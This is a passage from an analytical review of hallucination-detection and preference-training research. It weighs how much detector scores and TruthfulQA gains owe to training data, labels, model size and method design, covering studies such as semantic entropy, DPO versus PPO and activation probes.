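| T5-base | HaluEval: human replies and ChatGPT's false ones | 0.702 |
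| T5-base | The chatbot's own replies, rewritten by GPT-4 | 0.762 |
| SelfCheckGPT, better version | None | 0.579 |
| SCALE | None | 0.687 |

The choice of training data changes T5-base's score by 0.137, enough to change whether training a detector looks worthwhile. SCALE, which checks a reply against the source piece by piece, scores 0.062 higher than T5-base trained on FADE but 0.075 lower than T5-base trained on the rewritten replies.

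The rewritten replies seem to have helped because they contain the kinds of error that the chatbot itself makes. In 54% of its own hallucinations, the chatbot attached an unsupported attribute to something in the conversation, compared with 53% in the rewritten data, 44% in HaluEval and 16% in FADE. The F1 scores rank the three datasets in the same order. Clean labels can't explain the gain, because when Zhang and colleagues checked 100 replies that GPT-4 had rewritten to be faithful, only 51 were.

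Part of the lead over HaluEval could come from a defect in HaluEval more than from any special quality in the new set. People wrote HaluEval's correct replies and ChatGPT wrote its false ones, so a detector could have learned to separate them by style, which wouldn't help on a test where GPT-4 wrote every reply. That would still be an effect of data. With 312 replies, the lead of 0.060 could also be partly chance.

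A second experiment changed only how the false examples were written. In *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) had language models write false replies for three conversation datasets. The prompt described a type of error and gave an example ("pattern guidance"), and it told the model to match the style of the correct replies. The researchers also made versions of the data without the guidance and without the style instructions, and trained a detector on each.

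Their most striking pair of numbers is an average F1 of 0.973 without pattern guidance and 0.908 with it. These numbers compare test sets, not training sets. Each is an average over detectors trained on all three kinds of data, so the difference means that unguided hallucinations are easier to spot. The effect of training data appears only when the test set stays the same. Averaged over the three conversation datasets, the results are:

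| Training hallucinations | F1 on guided test set | F1 on unguided test set |
|---|---|---|
| With pattern guidance | 0.938 | 0.969 |
| Without pattern guidance | 0.856 | 0.986 |

On the harder test, guidance in the training data raises the score by 0.082. Removing the style instructions has a much smaller effect, lowering the score from 0.938 to 0.930. But if two teams each train and test on their own synthetic data, as often happens, one would report 0.938 and the other 0.986, even though the higher-scoring detector does worse on the harder hallucinations.

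The same paper shows more clearly what training data must contain. One of the three error types was a reply that confuses one entity with another. When Xie and colleagues removed examples of this type from the training data, the average F1 on such errors fell from 0.880 to 0.640. Language models that were prompted to find the errors, without training, scored 0.634. Nearly all of the trained detector's advantage over prompting on this error type therefore came from having seen examples of it. Removing the other two types, nonsensical and irrelevant replies, lowered F1 by at most 0.024, presumably because a detector can recognize such replies without examples.

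The model that wrote the test answers matters too. Zhang and colleagues ran one prompted GPT-3.5 detector on four older test collections. Its F1 was 0.780 on answers from models of about 2020 and 0.130 on a late-2023 collection that includes GPT-4's answers. They conclude that hallucinations from newer models are harder to detect, which may be right, but F1 also falls when hallucinations become rarer. A detector that flags 80% of hallucinations and 20% of correct answers has an F1 of 0.80 if half the answers are hallucinated, and about 0.29 if 5% are. The four collections also differ in their tasks and labels, so the drop in F1 doesn't measure the effect of the answering model alone.

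These experiments show that data can move a detector's score by as much as many papers claim for a new design. They don't show that data explains *most* gains. Neither team trained several detector designs on the same data, so there is no measured effect of design to compare with 0.137 or 0.082.

### Preference data and truthfulness

Research on training models has both halves of the comparison. The relevant stage is preference training, in which a model learns from prompts that each come with two answers, one marked as better. Researchers have proposed many algorithms for it. The most common is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which minimizes

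loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(better)/p₀(better)) − log(p(worse)/p₀(worse))])

Here p is the probability that the model now gives an answer, p₀ is the probability before this training, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. At the start, p equals p₀, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.63.

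PPO, an older algorithm, first uses the same pairs to train a reward model, which predicts how good an answer is. The main model then generates new answers, and PPO adjusts the model toward the ones with a high predicted reward. This takes more computation than DPO.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied the data and the algorithm separately on one model, the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2. The model scored 56.6 on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, before preference training. After DPO, it scored between 54.7 and 69.3, depending on which of 14 datasets was used. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, stayed between 54.7 and 55.7 throughout. The choice of data therefore greatly affected how often the model endorsed misconceptions, with almost no effect on how much it knew.

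They then gave PPO and DPO exactly the same pairs from five of the datasets, cutting the larger ones down to 60,908 pairs. The truthfulness scores were:

| Dataset | Full size | DPO, full dataset | DPO, same pairs as PPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 500,000 | 67.4 | 56.2 | 54.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 20,465 | 58.5 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 65.6 | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| Nectar | 180,099 | 68.2 | 68.1 | 60.1 |
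| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 71.5 |

PPO beat DPO by 0.7 points on average over all the abilities tested, with the largest gains in coding and safety. But truthfulness fell by an average of 2.5 points, or 1.1 without the Nectar dataset. On UltraFeedback, PPO raised truthfulness by 2.2 points. A team that tested on only one of these two datasets would therefore report either that PPO makes models more truthful or that it does serious harm, depending on whether it chose UltraFeedback or Nectar.

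A range grows with the number of options, so the range over 14 datasets can't be compared fairly with the difference between two algorithms. A better measure is the average change in score when one thing is swapped. On average, swapping PPO for DPO on the same dataset moves truthfulness 3.4 points up or down, while swapping one of the five datasets for another moves it 7.2 points with DPO and 7.8 with PPO. The data therefore matters about twice as much as the algorithm in this comparison. This supports the paper's ordering, which puts data first and the algorithm second, although the algorithm's effect is not negligible.

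The third and fourth columns also show the effect of dataset size. Cutting StackExchange to about an eighth of its size lowered truthfulness by 11.2 points, and cutting HH-RLHF lowered it by 5.6. Cutting Nectar barely reduced it. More pairs usually mean more training steps, so some of the benefit may come from longer training. Either way, a paper that used all of StackExchange for its own method and only a sample for the competing one could credit its method with a large gain that was due to the difference in dataset size.

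In Ivison and colleagues' PPO experiments, a larger reward model helped less than this view would predict. When they replaced the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 53.0% to 58.0%, but the average over all tests rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. Adding more kinds of data to the smaller reward model raised its benchmark score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the model trained with it got slightly worse on average (61.6), so improving one component doesn't necessarily improve the final model.

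#### Does data do the same for every model?

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five preference datasets on newer models, using DPO and keeping all training settings fixed. Llama 3.1 8B scored 46.8 on TruthfulQA before DPO and between 47.4 and 56.8 after it, depending on the dataset. Qwen 2.5 7B started at 51.6 and ended between 52.1 and 54.5. The gap between the best and worst datasets was 9.4 points for Llama and 2.4 for Qwen, so it isn't safe to correct one model's results using a data effect measured on another.

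One of the Llama results is hard to explain as a reduction in hallucination. Training on a dataset of only computer code raised Llama's TruthfulQA score by 9.3 points, nearly as much as the best general dataset did. But its MMLU score fell by 2.3 points, and its score on a set of school science questions (ARC-Challenge) fell by 9.9. The same code data raised Qwen's TruthfulQA score by 0.5 points. Examples of code are unlikely to have taught Llama facts, but the training may have made it more reluctant to choose confident-sounding misconceptions.

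The researchers then built their own dataset, UltraMix, by filtering the other five. A language model rated each prompt, and a reward model checked whether the answer marked as better really was. In four of the five datasets, the reward model's ranking matched the label for only 70 to 80% of pairs. UltraMix keeps 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than the best of the original sets. It yields TruthfulQA scores of 63.3 on Llama and 58.0 on Qwen, higher than every other dataset in the comparison except an earlier version of UltraMix.

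This is strong evidence that data selection matters and that more data isn't always better. But the title claims more than the experiments support, because Djuhera and colleagues used DPO every time and so could not measure what a different algorithm would have added. They also looked at the benchmark results of a first version, added examples where it was weak, and reported the final version's results on the same benchmarks. This probably inflates UltraMix's scores on coding and instruction following. It matters less for truthfulness, where the first version had already reached 61.5 on Llama.

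UltraMix also shows a difficulty with the view. Filtering pairs with a reward model is a designed procedure that another team could apply to other data. If it counts as "data", then much of the method is classified as data by definition. To find where a gain comes from, researchers need to check whether a competing method received the same filtered examples.

### Many algorithms on the same data

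The reverse experiment fixes the data and varies the algorithm. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) carried out about 240 training runs in one code base. One part compares eight algorithms on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, although only five ran at the largest size. Another part compares 20 versions of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, with five seeds each. All the training examples and the main test are grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, and the study does not measure hallucination.

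The versions of DPO differ in their loss. IPO, for example, replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one, while SimPO drops p₀ from the formula and divides each answer's log-probability by its length. None of the other 19 versions performed significantly better than plain DPO after Li corrected for the number of comparisons, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Each version was introduced in a paper that claimed an improvement, so this is the best single piece of evidence that new algorithms often add little when the data and the model are the same.

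The study's results support a weaker claim than its summary that "loss functions are worth about 1 point". The best loss function, ORPO, averaged 53.9%, against 49.8% for plain DPO. This 4.1-point difference fails a strict test with five runs on each side, but it may still be real. The study also used default settings, and some loss functions might have done better with tuning.

The study did find that some algorithms perform better than others. At 1.5 billion parameters, an online method called SGRPO reached 58.0%, compared with 49.1% for DPO in the eight-algorithm comparison. SGRPO has the model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the successful attempts, so the model learns from new examples that it generates itself. SGRPO also used about twelve times as much computation as ordinary training on correct solutions, which reached 54.4%. Whether its lead counts as a gain from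 method, data or computation depends partly on how those terms are defined, but someone with only the original data and little computation could not have obtained it.

Li also tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on material they had not trained on. The gap between the best and worst algorithm, 19.3 points on GSM8K, shrank to 0.5 points on both harder mathematics and tests of general reasoning. The general reasoning result is little help in comparing algorithms, because training barely changed those scores, whichever algorithm was used. The untrained model averaged 59.3%, and the trained models averaged between 59.0% and 59.5%.

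#### How much is model size worth?

By the study's estimate, model size accounts for about 50 points, far more than anything else it varied. Before any further training, the 0.5-billion-parameter model solved 19.6% of the problems and the 7-billion one solved 75.8%. But the results didn't rise steadily with size. The 1.5-billion model solved 31.2% and the 3-billion one only 10.7%.

A model with twice the parameters is unlikely to be three times worse at arithmetic, and the difference comes from how the answers were marked. Strict matching accepts an answer only in the expected format, while flexible matching looks for the number elsewhere in the text. The 3-billion model scores 10.7% under strict matching and 62.9% under flexible matching, so most of its apparent weakness was a failure to follow the required format. Much of the jump from 10.7% to 75.8% at the next size must also be a change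 in formatting.

The table gives strict and flexible accuracy in percent. "Correct solutions" means ordinary training on worked answers. A dash marks a score the study does not report.

| Training | 1.5B strict | 1.5B flexible | 3B strict | 3B flexible | 7B strict | 7B flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | – | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | – |
| Correct solutions | 54.7 | 55.6 | 18.0 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
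| DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 | 16.5 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Format doesn't explain the whole difference, since the trained models' flexible scores still rise by 36 to 42 points between 3 and 7 billion parameters. But the 3-billion model is a poor baseline, because every kind of training shown here lowered its flexible score by about 20 points. Part of the rise may have occurred because training didn't lower the 7-billion model's score in the same way.

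Comparing the 1.5 and 7 billion parameter models avoids most of these problems. Strict and flexible scores nearly agree at 1.5 billion, and the prompts at both sizes included eight worked examples, whereas the smallest model's prompt included none. From 1.5 to 7 billion, flexible accuracy rises by between 25 and 38 points for the five algorithms that ran at both sizes. The gap between the best and worst of these five is 12.5 points at 1.5 billion and 4.7 at 7 billion. So size matters more than the choice among these algorithms, but by a smaller margin than the paper's 50-to-1 ratio.

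Any such ratio also depends on how much each factor is varied. Starting from 1.5 billion parameters instead of 0.5 billion changes the gain attributed to size, and the data do not show how many extra parameters are equivalent to one new loss function.

#### The reversal between 3 and 7 billion parameters

The study's best-known result is that the best and worst methods swapped places between the two largest model sizes. Training on correct solutions came first and SimPO last at 3 billion parameters, but at 7 billion SimPO came first with 85.8% and training on correct solutions came last with 76.4%. If rankings can reverse like this, a method's contribution depends on model size, and a gain on a small model is not evidence of a gain on a large one.

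Format also explains part of this. Under flexible matching at 7 billion parameters, DPO leads with 85.0%, followed by IPO (83.1%), KTO (82.5%), SimPO (81.0%) and training on correct solutions (80.3%). SimPO drops to fourth from first under strict matching. Its strict score is higher than its flexible one, which may mean that the flexible rule sometimes extracted the wrong number, so neither rule measures correct arithmetic perfectly.

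The drop in ranking for training on correct solutions is more robust. Even with flexible matching, this method beats DPO by 1.4 points at 3 billion parameters and trails it by 4.7 at 7 billion. But the 1.4-point lead is small, and because of a fault in the code, each 7-billion score amounts to a single run. The safest reading is that the order of algorithms can change with model size, and that SimPO's rise to first place largely reflects formatting. Li acknowledges that format contributes to the reversal but still recommends SimPO for models of this size.

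The marking rule thus made model size appear to have a large effect, just as word-overlap rules can make a detector appear to outperform others. Researchers who credit gains to scale need to check the labels as carefully as those who credit a method.

### Truthfulness scores and general capability

Other evidence comes from comparing many existing models instead of training new ones. If larger and more capable models automatically score higher on a truthfulness benchmark, a higher score is not evidence that anyone found a way to make models more truthful. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test for safety benchmarks. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

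The test has three steps. First, they collect the scores of many models on a dozen benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescale each benchmark to have the same average and spread. Second, they find the weighted sum of these scores along which the models differ most, known as the first principal component, and use it as each model's capability score. For 26 chat models, this one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the benchmark results. Third, they compute the Spearman correlation between capability and the safety benchmark. This ranks the models on both and compares the ranks:

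ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If both lists rank five models in the same order except that two adjacent models are swapped, the sum of d² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. ρ is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders, and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Scores on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA correlated strongly with capability (ρ = 0.81) and with training compute (ρ = 0.83). Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so TruthfulQA tracked general capability at least as closely as a typical capability benchmark does. Among 27 base models (those without chat training), TruthfulQA's correlation with capability was 0.70.

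Some measures do not improve consistently with model capability. A test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat the user's preferred answer, had a correlation of −0.67, which means that more capable models tended to do worse. For two measures of calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the correlation with accuracy was 0.20 for root-mean-square calibration error and 0.96 for the Brier score. Two benchmarks with similar names and purposes can therefore differ widely in how much a better base model improves their scores.

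#### How stable the correlations are

A correlation across models depends on which models are in the sample. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from R-Judge, a benchmark for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. In R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides which are unsafe. The correlation between MMLU scores and the share of harmless records that a model correctly judged safe was 0.85 across the first nine models and 0.16 across 20 models.

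This result applies to only one measure, though it is sometimes given as a reason to distrust the whole approach. On the same 20 models, two other ways of scoring R-Judge still correlated strongly with MMLU, at 0.76 for F1 and 0.71 for balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records. Unlike the measure that collapsed, both give credit for catching unsafe records. Wang and colleagues didn't test TruthfulQA or any other measure of hallucination, so their result doesn't refute the earlier one.

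A correlation over nine models establishes little. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval is roughly 0.41 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.85 over nine models and roughly −0.32 to 0.57 for the correlation of 0.16 over 20, so the two intervals overlap. In another comparison from the same paper, two safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 over seven models, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but 0.02 over 18. When the researchers drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

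By the same approximation, the TruthfulQA correlation of 0.81 across 26 models has an interval of about 0.61 to 0.91. The true uncertainty is larger because several models come from the same developer and share data and design, but the correlation is still very unlikely to be near zero.

#### Across models and within one model

A gain on a single model may not be a gain in capability, even when the score correlates strongly with capability across models. Ren and colleagues make this point about the Brier score, which can compare calibration methods fairly on one model but mostly measures accuracy when the models differ. The same holds for TruthfulQA. In the experiments with Tülu 2, preference data moved the truthfulness score across a range of 14.6 points while MMLU stayed within one point, so the data changed something other than general knowledge.

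Supporters of this view tend to make the claims about model size and data together, but the evidence for each concerns a different comparison. Model size and capability explain much of why one model scores higher than another on TruthfulQA, but not why the same model scores higher after one kind of training than after another. For that difference, the evidence suggests that data matters more than the algorithm, though it comes from a handful of studies that measure truthfulness by the score on one benchmark of common misconceptions.

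## The view that method design makes a real difference

People who develop new methods claim that some designs measure something an older design can't, however much data or computation the older one gets. They don't usually deny that labels, data and model size also matter. If they are right, running the old method with the same labels, data and model size as the new one closes only part of the performance gap.

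Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, make the clearest argument of this kind. An existing detector, which they call naive entropy, has a model answer the same question several times and measures how much the wording varies. But a model can express the same answer in many ways, so naive entropy overstates the model's uncertainty when only the wording varies. Their own detector, semantic entropy, measures how much the meaning varies.

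Entropy is a measure of spread. For outcomes with probabilities p,

H = −Σ p log p

which is 0 if only one outcome is possible and grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. Each wording has one meaning (given the question), so the chain rule for entropy gives

H(wordings) = H(meanings) + H(wordings, once the meaning is fixed)

Naive entropy estimates the left side, but only the first term on the right concerns doubt about the facts. A new design can separate the two terms on the right, whereas sampling a thousand answers instead of ten would only give a better estimate of their sum.

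### How semantic entropy works

The procedure has three steps.

1. The model answers the question ten times, with enough randomness that the answers can differ. It also gives one answer with almost no randomness, and this is the answer that the detector has to judge.
2. A language model sorts the ten answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" share a group. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for this step.
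3. The probabilities of the answers in each group are added up, and the formula for H is applied to the groups.

Suppose the question is what the capital of Australia is. Six of the ten answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. In the simplest version, p is the share of answers in each group, and with natural logarithms

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

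H would have been 0 if all ten answers had meant Canberra, and 2.30 if they had named ten different cities. If no two answers use exactly the same words, computing H from wordings instead of meanings gives 2.30 in all three cases, so it doesn't distinguish the confident model from the confused one.

The simple version needs no token probabilities, so it can be used on models where these aren't available. The full version weights each answer by its probability, adjusted for length. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well.

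The grouping step can go wrong. In one example, the question was when a British broadcaster launched its digital service. Some sampled answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The grouping model treated these as different meanings, so the detector flagged a correct answer.

Semantic entropy also misses some errors because it targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the seed. A model that has learned a common misconception may give the same wrong answer ten times, in which case H is 0. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report a similar problem with a probe that measures how much activations vary across ten samples. Its AUROC on TruthfulQA is 0.27, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which they attribute to the model repeating popular myths with little variation. A design that suits one type of error can therefore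 do worse than chance on another.

### The 2024 results

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five question sets, four on general or scientific knowledge and one on simple arithmetic. Six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answered in single sentences. GPT-4 labeled each answer by comparing it with the reference answer. The scores are averages over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

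| Detector | Labelled examples | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | None | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Up to 20, in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | None | 0.691 |
| Probe on the final activations | 400 per question set | 0.687 |

P(True) prompts the model with its own sampled answers and a question about whether the main one is true. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "true".

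The comparison with naive entropy is the most informative about design. Both detectors measure entropy over sampled answers from the same model, and neither uses labels. The main difference is the grouping, which adds 0.099. This is close to an ablation, except that the grouping brings in GPT-3.5, an outside model more capable than several of the models under test. GPT-3.5 only had to judge whether two answers meant the same thing, not whether they were true, so it probably didn't supply the facts. But a team that copies the design with a weaker grouping model may not get the same gain.

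Model size doesn't explain the result either. Semantic entropy's average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) seemed to improve with size, so Farquhar and colleagues suggested that it might become more competitive on very capable models.

The win over the trained probe is harder to interpret because the probe read the model's final hidden state, and Farquhar and colleagues describe no search over other layers. Later probes with a better choice of layer perform much better, as the comparisons below show.

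They also adapted the method to longer text, using biographies of 21 people that GPT-4 had written. A language model split each biography into claims and wrote six questions that each claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. Semantic entropy again beat P(True) and simply asking the model to judge the claim. This test was much smaller than the first, with only 150 claims, 45 of them false.

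### How semantic entropy has fared since

Two later comparisons let us check the value of the grouping step again, because they include both semantic entropy and the length-normalized entropy of wordings, which Farquhar and colleagues used as naive entropy. Both use a judge model for the labels. *The Illusion of Progress* averages its scores over three sets of factual questions, and Li and colleagues average theirs over their question-answering datasets.

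| Comparison | Answering model | Naive entropy | Semantic entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Progress*, no examples in prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.617 | 0.760 | 0.725 |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.633 | 0.712 | 0.570 |
| *The Illusion of Progress*, five examples | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.759 | 0.773 | 0.784 |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.659 | 0.732 | 0.645 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.661 | 0.625 | 0.760 |
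| | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.697 | 0.660 | 0.712 |
| | Qwen3 8B | 0.647 | 0.590 | 0.666 |
| | Qwen3 14B | 0.625 | 0.587 | 0.672 |

The first comparison supports the 2024 result. Without examples in the prompt, semantic entropy has the best average of all six detectors on both models, and its scores also changed relatively little when the judge replaced ROUGE. Grouping adds 0.143 on Llama and 0.079 on Mistral. With five short example answers in the prompt, the gain on Llama shrinks to 0.014, and perplexity, which needs only one answer, scores slightly higher than semantic entropy. This fits the theory, since short answers can vary less in wording, which leaves less variation for grouping to remove. On Mistral, though, the gain hardly changes.

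In Li and colleagues' results, grouping *lowers* the detection score on all four models, by between 0.036 and 0.057, and perplexity beats both kinds of entropy. This may be because they used five samples per question instead of ten. If the detector only counts answers, five samples allow only seven combinations of group sizes, so the detector gives many questions the same score. Another possible reason is that their question-answering datasets include multiple-choice questions, where the wording of a correct answer varies little. Li and colleagues don't test either explanation.

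The problem is clearer in mathematics. On Li and colleagues' two sets of arithmetic problems, semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.509 with Llama 3.1 8B, against 0.760 for the entropy of wordings. One of the two sets, SVAMP, was also among the five used in the 2024 study, but there the models replied in one sentence, while here they wrote out their reasoning. Two correct solutions with different steps may not imply each other, so the grouping model might put every solution in its own group. Every problem would then get the maximum entropy, and the AUROC would be 0.5. Whatever the cause, grouping improves detection greatly for sentence-length factual answers but worsens it for some other kinds of output.

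Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results are sometimes a poor guide to semantic entropy, because they ran probes that predict it from a model's activations instead of running the sampling method. The idea comes from *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) and avoids the extra computation of sampling at test time. The version listed under that name scored 0.52 on TruthfulQA and 0.67 on HaluBench. A low score for the probe could mean that semantic entropy is a bad signal or that the probe predicts it badly.

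Li and colleagues compared a probe with the quantity it was trained to imitate. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe surprisingly does better on question answering, scoring 0.810 against 0.625. A probe can outperform its training target if the target is noisy, as an entropy computed from five samples is, because the probe averages out some of the noise. But on Llama 3.2 3B the two scores are almost the same (0.658 and 0.660), and noise doesn't explain why one model should benefit so much and the other not at all.

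### Probes trained on labelled answers

The largest recent gains over semantic entropy come from probes trained on labelled data. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses web search to label which names, dates and citations a model invented in long answers, then trains simple linear probes on the model's activations to flag such inventions as the text is generated. A summary from MATS, a research training programme, gives an AUROC of 0.90 for the probes on Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy.

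This gap of 0.19 can't be attributed to design alone, because the probes learned from labelled entities and semantic entropy used no labels. The semantic entropy baseline may also have been weaker than necessary. For each entity, the researchers cut the text off just before it and sampled ten continuations. Farquhar and colleagues had decided against simply resampling sentences in long text, because the new sentences often covered a different aspect of the subject, which looks like doubt about the facts. They wrote questions for each claim instead. Cutting the text right before a name leaves less freedom to change the subject, so the problem may be smaller here, but no one seems to have compared the question-based version with the probes.

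The probe developers also tried asking the model whether its own statement was true. This worked to some extent on short trivia answers and much less well on long ones. They conclude that the activations hold information that the model's answers don't reliably reflect. The probe's advantage is real for a user who has labels, but it would be better evidence about activations if the questioning method had received the same labels, for instance through fine-tuning.

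*Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) found a model's internal signals much less informative. In a pilot experiment, Llama 3 8B wrote long answers to 200 prompts on a wide range of subjects, and the researchers checked whether signals such as its token probabilities predicted which claims were correct. None did so reliably better than guessing. This doesn't contradict the 0.90, because the researchers didn't use a probe trained on labelled activations, but it suggests that the untrained signals were not enough for long text. Labelling errors may partly explain the result, since a language model (apparently the same 8-billion-parameter one) wrote the search queries and judged the results, and random errors in labels pull AUROC toward 0.5.

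*Grounding Probes* (2026) trains linear probes on the activations of an observer, a second model that reads an answer it didn't write. Even on their weakest task, summarization, these probes score between 0.770 and 0.838. The observer's activations can reflect the uncertainty of the model that wrote the answer only through the text. When an answer should follow a source, a probe may therefore succeed by comparing the text with the source rather than by detecting that uncertainty. The paper doesn't test a probe on the writing model's own activations under the same conditions, so the value of access to them is still unknown. It also doesn't test a more complex probe than a linear one, a comparison that would show whether design adds anything once the labels and activations are fixed.

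### Layer differences, joined layers and a single layer

Hussain and Kantarcioglu made a comparison of this kind, and the result was unfavorable to their own new method, DRIFT. DRIFT takes the activations at four depths in the upper part of the network, averages each over the tokens of the answer, and takes the difference between each of the six possible pairs. A logistic regression then predicts hallucination from these differences. The ablated version joins the activations without subtracting them. The third probe, the older SAPLMA, uses only the last token at a single layer, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu chose by cross-validation. The table gives the average AUROC over 12 models.

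| Probe | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| DRIFT (layer differences) | 0.669 | 0.879 |
| Same activations, joined | 0.718 | 0.883 |
| SAPLMA (one layer) | 0.706 | 0.879 |

The subtraction adds nothing measurable on HaluBench and seems to hurt performance on TruthfulQA, where the joined version scores higher on all 12 models. The biggest gap, 0.146, is on Qwen3 32B, where the researchers had to extract the activations again after a numerical failure. Without that model, the average gap is still 0.040.

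The ablation isn't perfectly controlled, because it also changes the number of layers. According to the paper, DRIFT uses layers at 60, 70, 80 and 85% of the network's depth, while the joined version uses only the first three. The joined version still does at least as well on average, even with one layer fewer.

Simple algebra explains why subtraction was unlikely to help. Logistic regression scores an answer by a weighted sum of its inputs. If a and b are the activations of two layers and w is a set of weights, then

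w·(b − a) = w·b − w·a

Any weighted sum of differences is therefore also a weighted sum of the joined activations, provided that both use the same layers. The reverse doesn't hold, because adding the same vector to every layer leaves all the differences unchanged. The differences therefore omit anything the layers have in common, and a signal of falsehood that persists through the upper layers would largely cancel out. DRIFT also has 12 inputs that a weighted sum can't reproduce, a similarity and a distance for each pair of layers. For Llama 3.3 70B, it has 49,164 inputs in total.

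DRIFT's new design discards information that more labels wouldn't restore, so here the argument for better design counts against it. DRIFT is also slower, taking 1.2 seconds per answer on Llama 3.3 70B with activations already in memory, compared with 0.5 for the joined version and 0.1 for SAPLMA.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu draw much the same conclusion, that the signal comes from the upper layers and not from the subtraction. They still credit learned differences with a lead of 0.30 over HalluShift, an earlier method that measures a single distance between two layers. That comparison is less fair, because their method, DRIFT, uses labels and HalluShift doesn't. HalluShift also scores 0.43 on TruthfulQA, which would become 0.57 if its output were reversed, so about half of the lead comes from the direction of its score.

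The choice of which tokens the probe reads may also have made a difference. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe on a single layer at 70% depth scores 0.709 on TruthfulQA when it averages over the answer's tokens. SAPLMA, apparently using the same layer but only the last token, scores 0.751. If the two runs were otherwise alike, the choice of tokens accounts for the 0.042 difference, which is larger than the 0.011 that DRIFT gains from using four layers instead of the best single layer.

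### Detectors with equal access to labels

Supervised probes beat most label-free detectors in both large comparisons, but that contrast changes the data along with the design. A better test compares supervised detectors with one another, and label-free detectors with one another. Li and colleagues' results allow this, because every detector works on the same stored answers and the same division into training and test sets. These are the AUROCs for question answering:

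| Detector | Uses labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |
| PRISM | Yes | 0.820 | 0.741 | 0.737 | 0.710 |
| ICR | Yes | 0.607 | 0.579 | 0.606 | 0.603 |
| MIND | No | 0.775 | 0.784 | 0.754 | 0.783 |
| HaloScope | No | 0.606 | 0.609 | 0.592 | 0.566 |
| CCS | No | 0.555 | 0.538 | 0.582 | 0.617 |

MIND and HaloScope both use the model's activations and no labels from the benchmark, but MIND scores 0.16 to 0.22 higher. It even outscores SAPLMA on two of the four models. This is probably the best evidence that design can matter a great deal and that a good way of creating training signals can sometimes replace labels. Newer designs aren't always better, though. ICR, which tracks how each layer updates the activations, is newer than SAPLMA but scores at least 0.13 lower on every model.

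However, detectors with the same name can be implemented differently. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's comparison, MIND scores 0.53 on TruthfulQA and 0.51 on RAGTruth, but they wrote their own version, which derives its training labels from an entropy cut-off. SAPLMA scores 0.46 on RAGTruth in their results. Li and colleagues, who had their models write new answers to the RAGTruth prompts, report scores between 0.70 and 0.78 for it.

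Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe one baseline, ACT, as logistic regression on joined activations, which nearly describes their own joined probe too. In their table, ACT scores 0.49 on TruthfulQA and 0.62 on HaluBench, while the joined probe scores 0.74 and 0.91. Two detectors with almost the same description and the same model shouldn't differ by at least 0.25, so details that the paper doesn't give must account for much of the gap. Those details are technically part of the method, but they aren't the design idea that a paper usually claims credit for.

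### Training objectives

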